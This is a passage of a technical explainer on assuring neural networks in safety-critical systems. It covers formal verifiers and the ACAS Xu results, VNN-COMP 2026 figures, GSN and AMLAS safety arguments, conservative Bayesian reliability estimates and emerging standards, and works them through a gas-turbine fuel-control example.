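Verifiers based on constraint solving write the network as a set of equations, add the opposite of the property to be proved (y > 1.2 if the property is y ≤ 1.2), and search for values that satisfy all of these constraints. The simplex method does this efficiently for linear equations, but max(0, z) is not linear. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method to handle it. It treats a neuron's values before and after the max as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and corrects them one at a time. It splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only after five corrections. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

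Katz and colleagues also proved that the search is NP-complete, so, as with checking extracted rules, no known method is fast on every network. Cheng and colleagues used another form of constraint solving, with a yes/no variable for each neuron. For their largest network, with four layers of 60 neurons, the solver ran out of time looking for the exact maximum speed, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s. Engineers who need only a safe limit are therefore better off proving one than searching for the exact maximum.

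Bound propagation passes intervals or linear bounds through the network layer by layer. It is sound: apart from rounding errors, every property it reports as proved holds. It is also incomplete, so it may end without an answer. Soundness matters more for a safety case, because a false proof may hide a hazard, while an inconclusive result causes delay.

A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose to prove the property, it splits a neuron or the input region, computes bounds for each part, and drops the parts where the property holds. It repeats this until no parts are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

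Many neurons never need splitting. For example, the turbine neuron with a = −2.0, b = 0.5 and c = 2.0 has a sum between 0.1 and 0.465 throughout the region of the second property, so it is always on there and the verifier can treat it as a linear formula.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. To replace the table, they trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the speeds and relative position of the two aircraft.

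The system's makers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered such tests insufficient for networks, which can fail on inputs between those tested. They used Reluplex to check ten properties. One is that the network must not prefer the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more.

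| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in that situation | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3, 4 | No "clear of conflict" with an intruder close ahead | 42 each | Proved for all |
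| 5, 6, 9, 10 | The right advisory in one particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7 | No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | Out of time |
| 8 | After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if they are far apart vertically | 1 | Violated |

The two violations had different causes. For property 8, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The violation of property 2 came from a mistake in the property. The developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

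Reluplex took more than four days in total to complete the proofs for property 1. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property in a standard version of this problem, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Those results come from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main part had 3,373 cases in 24 sets, up from 16 sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each case was a network with one property and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line-based bounds with branch and bound on a graphics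 processor. It settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | about 6 min on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
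| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove bounds on its behaviour. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its cases are easier because they let only one pixel change, and the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z). The teams that proposed the problems also chose many of the cases because they were difficult, so 94% is not the success rate to expect on a new project. The turbine network, with 81 parameters and two inputs, is far smaller than any network in the table, and even VGGNet-16 is tiny compared with a large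 language model.

Splitting accounts for much of the success. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then applies bound propagation without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, just over a quarter as many as the winner.

A case can also be settled by a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property. For the traffic signs, the winner proved none of the properties and found 36 counterexamples. Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but lowers its accuracy. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of small test photos correctly, and verification showed that 66.0% kept their correct label when every pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were verified to keep their correct label under changes of that size.

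The 2026 competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a more expressive language for specifying properties. It can describe two copies of a network side by side, which engineers need for requirements such as "at the same temperature, a higher speed never leads to more fuel". Four verifiers found counterexamples in all 50 cases of a set that tested whether ACAS Xu networks behave monotonically.

### Properties that miss the hazard

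A true property may be too weak to prevent an accident. After a loss of load, the output range is too weak, and even the second property is. The second property allows 0.25 kg/s when the speed is above 103%, which is 0.05 kg/s more than the unloaded shaft needs to keep a constant speed. The shaft would gain 0.5% of rated speed per second and pass 105% after four seconds.

A reviewer can find such weaknesses by simulating the system with the network's commands replaced by the worst ones that the proved properties allow. If the simulated shaft goes into overspeed, the properties do not rule out the hazard. The reviewer should also trace every hazard in the analysis to a property. A requirement to cut the fuel when the generator disconnects cannot be a property of this network, because the network has no input showing whether the generator is connected.

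The properties of ACAS Xu likewise concern one advisory at a time. None of them covers whether two aircraft that follow the advisories stay apart, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of whole encounters. Verifiers can do something similar for small systems by including a model of the machine. One set in the 2026 competition contained 12 control problems with two to six state variables. The task was to prove that a system that starts in a safe set of states never leaves it. The best verifiers proved this for six problems and found counterexamples for the other six. Such a proof addresses the hazard much more directly, but the reviewer then has to compare the model with measurements from the real machine.

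### Inputs outside the proved region

The second turbine property does not cover a temperature of 50%, so a cold turbine at 104% speed could still receive too much fuel. A reviewer should compare the input region covered by the proof with the full range of the sensors and with operating records, including those of start-ups and faults. If real inputs can fall outside that region, the system needs a runtime check that detects this and transfers control from the network to something else.

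For images, the regions are usually tiny. Most proofs establish local robustness, which means no small change to one particular image alters the network's answer. In one set of competition problems, based on an indoor robot's camera, the permitted camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than the camera would move in ordinary use. The winner proved 93 of those 100 properties. Proofs about 100 images also do not cover other images. A reviewer can treat them as a sample, and should ask how the developers chose the images and whether the permitted changes are as large as those expected in service.

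### Rounding, and mistakes by the verifier

Most verifiers use exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, a common 32-bit format that cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting first gives 1 in both formats. A network may therefore produce different outputs on another processor or with another software library. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that exploit such differences and found some that disproved a verifier's claims.

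A margin solves this problem for the turbine. If all values stay below 8 and the output weights below 1, the rounding errors from the network's about 120 operations in single precision add up to less than 0.0001 kg/s. A proof that the flow never exceeds 0.999 kg/s leaves a margin of 0.001 kg/s below the limit of 1.0, which is more than enough to cover them. The reviewer should ask for this calculation and confirm that the installed weights and number format match those in the proof. If the developers convert the network to 8-bit numbers after the proof, they have to prove the property again.

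Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers and the winner gave one. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. No competitor refuted ACT's proofs, but the designers had already removed most images with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

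A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. To check a proof, a reviewer can repeat it with a second verifier built on a different method, and run both verifiers on problems with known answers, such as the 100 in the competition. Some verifiers can already write out their proofs for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues want to make this compulsory in the long term. It would be especially useful for programs such as Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool and which came second with 3,108 settled cases.

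### Stating that there is a pedestrian

Engineers can write down a region such as "above 103%" for speed or temperature because these quantities have names and units, but nobody can do the same for all images that contain a pedestrian, for the reasons Salay and Czarnecki gave. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the same problem with traffic signs and traffic lights. In one of their examples, changing a single pixel makes a network classify a red light as green.

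Local robustness avoids the definition by starting from an image that a person has labelled. The property is then that the network still reports a pedestrian for every image close to this one. For object detectors, the competition's property is that at least one bounding box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. These properties depend on the label. If the labeller overlooked a pedestrian and the network does too, a verifier may prove that the network overlooks the pedestrian in every similar image. The reviewer should therefore have other people relabel a sample of the images.

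Another approach describes the images by a few meaningful quantities. In one set of competition problems, a second neural network generates pictures of a car ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the tested network's estimate of the distance stays close to the distance used to generate each picture. With only five inputs, the range to check is easy to specify and can include many different pictures. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so a reviewer needs to compare these with real photographs and look for conditions missing from the generated pictures, such as a car half hidden by spray.

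Developers can also restrict the proof to the part of the system whose inputs are named quantities, as Cheng and colleagues did with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. As with rules extracted from such a part, the reviewer can read the property as an ordinary traffic rule but needs separate evidence about the network that detects vehicles in the camera images, such as measured rates of missed vehicles. If that network misses a vehicle on the left, the property does not cover the resulting input, and the proof does not rule out a move into the vehicle.

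## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers who have proved a bound on the turbine network, tested the monitor and compared the speed sensors still need an argument that these results together show the turbine is safe. The proof may hold only for a range of inputs that a separate check has to enforce, and that check may share a power supply with the monitor. The engineers have to write down such connections in the safety case so that a reviewer can question them.

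### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised type of diagram. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its elements. A goal is a claim, such as "the shaft stays below 105% speed". A strategy explains how the engineers split a claim into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence for a claim that needs no further splitting. Context states the conditions in which a claim is meant to hold. Assumptions are statements that the engineers take as true without arguing for them. Part of the turbine's argument could look like this:

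- Goal: The fuel control keeps the shaft below 105% of rated speed.
  - Context: This model of turbine, driving a generator, with frozen weights.
  - Assumption: The hazard analysis has found every cause of overspeed.
  - Strategy: Argue separately over each cause.
    - Goal: A wrong command from the network does not lead to overspeed.
      - Solution: Results of 15,000 simulated handovers to the fallback.
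    - Goal: A corrupted weight does not lead to overspeed.
      - Solution: Results of tests with injected bit flips.
    - Goal: A false speed reading does not lead to overspeed.
      - Undeveloped.

GSN has a symbol for an undeveloped goal, one that still lacks support, so a gap like the last one is easy to find. Gaps in the reasoning are harder to find, and a useful test is to ask whether the top goal could be false even if every goal below it were true. Here it could, because a fuel valve that sticks open also causes overspeed and is not among the listed causes.

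Engineers often reuse arguments as patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that an argument reused in the wrong place can be dangerous. For example, a pattern written for a network with frozen weights would leave out the hazards of a network that keeps learning in service.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known patterns for machine learning belong to AMLAS, a University of York method. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it for general use in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Safety engineers and developers follow the method while they build the network. They fill in one pattern at the end of each stage, and go back a stage when they find a problem. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

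1. Scoping. The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the network has to meet. The example network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames. A reviewer should ask how the team derived these figures. At 30 frames per second, the last one still allows a false sign about every three seconds, so it is acceptable only if later software combines several frames before the car brakes.
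2. Requirements. The team translates these requirements into something it can measure on a network. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced boxes. The reviewer should look for a network that would pass the translated requirement and violate the original. A detector that found 90% of the signs without any false detections, and never found the rest, could score 0.90 while falling short of the required 95%. Paterson and colleagues accordingly expect the team to show that the chosen score satisfies all the original requirements.
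3. Data. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For completeness, the example lists levels of rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view, which makes 1,728 combinations. The reviewer should ask which of them have no images. The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, so the reviewer should also compare those with real photographs.
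4. Learning. The developers record their choices in a log and compare candidate networks on an internal set of test data. The reviewer should ask how many candidates they compared. If 100 networks each have a true error rate of 1% and make their errors independently, the best of them will probably make three errors or fewer in 1,000 cases instead of the expected ten. That score reflects luck, so the safety case should not rely on it.
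5. Verification. Other people test the chosen network on data that the developers have not used, with plenty of difficult cases, and prove properties where they can. The reviewer should ask what happened after any failed round. If the developers retrained the network to fix the failures, the same test data no longer provides an independent check.
6. Deployment. The team checks the network on the real hardware and monitors it in service. In the example, the car's computer stores the weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification there. The reviewer should ask who will receive the monitoring results and what they can change. For an AI system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and this led the team to re-evaluate the hazard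 analysis.

AMLAS covers the network but not the rest of the system. The scoping pattern contains an explicit assumption that the system's hazard analysis has produced the right requirements, so an engineer who overlooks overspeed as a hazard can complete all six stages without noticing the omission. The method also focuses on networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service.

Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, a wildfire alert system and a car's emergency braking. An independent group did the braking study. These projects show that engineers can follow the method to completion, but not whether systems assured this way have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues themselves consider how to define precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements to be open questions.

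### A safety argument for the turbine

Suppose the turbine has the output limits, monitor and conventional fallback described earlier, but still no separate overspeed trip. The monitor accounts for the shaft's acceleration. The table summarises the argument, and its last column lists the parts of the turbine on which several rows depend.

| Hazard and cause | Technique | Evidence | Main assumptions | Shared parts |
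|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overspeed from a wrong command | Monitor and fallback | Proof of the monitor's code, 3,000 hours without a handover, 15,000 simulated handovers | Readings at most 0.3% too low; the valve stops the rise in 0.8 s | Speed sensors, fuel valve |
| Overspeed from a corrupted weight | Checksum, then handover to the fallback | Tests with injected bit flips | The stored sums match the weights; the fallback runs on other hardware | Speed sensors, fuel valve |
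| Overspeed from a false speed reading | Comparison of two speed sensors, then shutdown | Tests with each sensor disturbed in turn | The sensors do not drift together | Speed sensors, fuel valve |
| Overheated blades from too much fuel | Clamp at 1.0 kg/s | Code review, tests on hot days | Overheating begins no lower than 1.05 kg/s | Fuel valve |
| Compressor surge from a sudden rise in fuel | Rate limit of 0.5 kg/s per second on increases | Code review, surge tests | Surge begins no lower than 0.8 kg/s per second | Fuel valve |

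In this design, rule extraction and proofs about the network support the claim that handovers are rare and help engineers find situations to add to the tests. They do not have rows of their own, but without the monitor they would have to provide all the evidence for the first row, which would require a much stronger result.

### When two techniques rest on the same part

The network, the monitor and the sensor comparison all use the speed sensors. The weak shared power supply described earlier makes both sensors read 2% low, so the comparison cannot detect the fault. The network responds to the low readings by commanding about 0.08 kg/s too much fuel. The monitor, designed for readings at most 0.3% too low, hands over too late, and the shaft speed can reach 106.7%.

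This fault changes the failure rate considerably. The earlier calculation, with one handover in 1,000 hours, gave 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Now suppose the power supply weakens once in 100,000 hours, and a technician with a separate instrument checks the sensors every 720 hours. On average the sensors read low for 360 hours before anyone notices, or 0.36% of the time. Every handover during that time can end in overspeed, which adds

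10⁻³ × 0.0036 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This one shared fault is 18 times as frequent as all the failures in the original calculation combined. It lowers the turbine from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though every test result in the table is still correct.

The fuel valve is in every row, so a valve that sticks open defeats all five techniques. Restoring the overspeed trip and giving it its own sensor, power supply and shut-off valve would solve both problems.

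Claims in a safety case can share assumptions as well as physical parts. If one simulator produced both the training records of load loss and the 15,000 test handovers, an error in its model of the valve affects both. A reviewer can find such cases by listing each assumption with the claims that rely on it. Any assumption that supports more than one claim should have its own evidence, and the reviewer should not multiply the failure rates of those claims as if they were independent.

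### Evidence about the process and the product

Some evidence in a safety case concerns how people developed the network, such as training records for the staff who labelled images, or a log of design decisions. Other evidence concerns the finished network, such as a proved bound on its output. Engineers disagree about how much weight to give the first kind.

Kurd and Kelly argue for evidence about the product because a careful process can still produce a dangerous network. Their four criteria all describe what the network does rather than how its developers organised their work. A team could label every turbine record twice, document every training run and hold every review on schedule, and the network could still command 0.7 kg/s after a loss of load. Engineers have decades of experience linking good processes to few faults in ordinary software, but far less in neural networks.

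Standards nevertheless require evidence about both the process and the product. IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques for each integrity level because nobody can directly test for a rate of one failure in 100 million hours. Records of the process also show whether the evidence about the product is believable. A test score means little if the developers trained on the test data, and assessors can't tell whether they did from the score alone.

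*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) gives process evidence a more precise role. It builds on an idea by John Rushby and Bev Littlewood that following a strict software process, such as aviation's DO-178C, gives some confidence that the software has no faults. A neural network cannot be perfect in quite the same sense, because even people disagree about the correct label for some images, so the best possible classifier would still make some errors. But good development can aim to remove the rest, and an assessor can state how confident they are that it has succeeded, then test that confidence against the network's performance in operation.

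### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference updates a belief when new evidence arrives. To apply it to a failure rate, an assessor normally has to say how likely every possible rate was before the test. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed belief, and Zhao and colleagues warn that common default choices can make the result dangerously optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this value". It then uses whichever detailed belief compatible with that statement gives the most pessimistic result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this worst case depends on which claim the assessor wants to make.

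At the turbine, suppose the design and test evidence gives the assessor 90% confidence (θ = 0.9) that the fuel control fails dangerously at a rate of at most ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The assessor wants to show that the rate is no higher than p = 10⁻⁶, the limit for SIL 2. The most pessimistic belief has two parts:

- If the assessor's statement is right, the rate is exactly ε. This is the highest rate the statement allows, so it makes a long run without failures as unlikely as possible for a good system.
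- If the statement is wrong, the rate is just above p. Such a system is too dangerous to accept but has the best chance of hiding it during the test.

After T hours without a dangerous failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

C = θ · e^(−εT) / (θ · e^(−εT) + (1 − θ) · e^(−pT))

After a million hours, the good system's share is 0.9 × e^(−0.2) = 0.737 and the bad system's share is 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.037. The confidence is therefore 0.737 / 0.774, or about 95%. A hundred turbines would together accumulate a million hours in 14 months. Without prior evidence, reaching 95% takes 3 million hours of testing, although the figure then has a slightly different meaning.

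| Confidence before operation | Failure-free hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 million |
| 70% | 2.6 million |
| 90% | 0.9 million |
| 94% | 0.2 million |

The method's main weakness is that the amount of testing depends on the assessor's prior belief, and nobody can measure whether that belief is right. In the table, raising that belief from 70% to 90% cuts the required testing by 1.7 million hours. With a weak prior belief, the method requires more hours than ordinary testing, so earlier evidence reduces testing only if it is strong.

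Zhao and colleagues sketch one way to obtain the earlier figure. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network answers correctly in small regions around known examples, and these regions cover all but a share ε of the inputs that occur in service. The network can then be wrong on at most that share. The assessor's confidence θ reflects doubts about the verifier and about whether all inputs in a region have the same correct answer. Zhao and colleagues regard deriving a number from other development activities as an open problem that will require expert judgement. The assessor may count each piece of evidence only once, so hours that contributed to the 90% cannot also be part of T.

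The formula also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that, as in ordinary testing, the hours count only for the software version that ran them. Recent work tries to carry some evidence over when the surroundings change. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an autonomous vehicle moves to conditions with slightly fewer difficult situations and completes 200 test scenarios there without failure. Confidence in its safety is 84.4% without earlier evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions. Adding more scenarios from the old conditions barely raises the confidence further.

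Another assumption is that one hour's outcome does not affect the next. A million hours of steady running may include only a handful of load losses, which are the events that test the monitor. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops this assumption and shows that conservative confidence then rises more slowly, reaches a maximum and falls towards zero, even though no test ever fails. One interpretation is that an extremely long run without failures may begin to suggest that the tests are all alike rather than that the system is safe. For the turbine, the assessor should count separate load losses and other demanding events as well as hours.

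### How far to trust the learned component

The design in the turbine table places little trust in the network. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach in general. They argue that classical safety engineering requires engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves, which is infeasible for machine learning, so engineers should surround the learned component with layers of simpler guards that they can understand.

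In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use Winther and Fredriksen's distinction between safe use of AI and safe AI, and observe that developers tend to drift towards safe AI as AI takes over more of a system. They consider this the wrong direction because making an opaque model trustworthy is very difficult and, in their view, attempts usually provide little credible assurance. For instance, training can suppress many of a large language model's harmful outputs, but the model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. They want regulators to assess the complete system in its setting and to require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms where the risk is high.

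No simple guard exists for tasks such as camera perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for such a task may itself need machine learning. If it does, the safety of a self-driving car depends on how often the two learned components fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that engineers cannot validate a claim that such failures are independent, so some evidence has to come from the components themselves.

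A safety case needs evidence about the network even when the guard is good. The turbine's failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ depends on the network reaching the switching point only once in 1,000 hours. If it did so every ten hours, the rate with the same monitor and fallback would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high for SIL 1.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Hawkins and colleagues let a team reduce the requirements on a network if conventional components provide redundancy, and minimal trust would take this form in an AMLAS safety case. The evidence needed about the network depends mostly on whether engineers can build a guard much simpler than the task. They can for the turbine, so they only need to show that handovers are rare. They can only partly do so for pedestrian detection, so they need both guards where possible and a full argument about the network.

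### Standards and approvals in December 2026

Developers still have few finished documents that show what a regulator will accept. The main one for industry in general will be ISO/IEC TS 22440, which turns the analysis in technical report TR 5469 into requirements. According to BSI, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. The turbine network with a restored trip would come under the second use. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements as a project in May 2024. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

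ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) explains how to apply ISO 26262, the established functional safety standard for road vehicles, to AI systems. It requires an assurance argument supported by evidence about requirements, data, testing and operation. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

In aviation, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well on new data. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis led a two-year project to find concrete ways to comply. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI.

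The matching industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI, both on aircraft and on the ground. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. A project that starts now can plan around the draft but should expect to revise its safety case.

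Regulators have approved systems with learned components without waiting for these standards. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which the system detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find. A trial can establish a rate like that, but not one as low as one failure in a billion hours. In December 2021 the German transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives a car in slow motorway traffic and uses neural networks to interpret camera images. That approval covered the whole vehicle's behaviour, with a driver ready to take over.

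The route to approval is less clear for critical functions on aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done between 2021 and 2024, describes great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.
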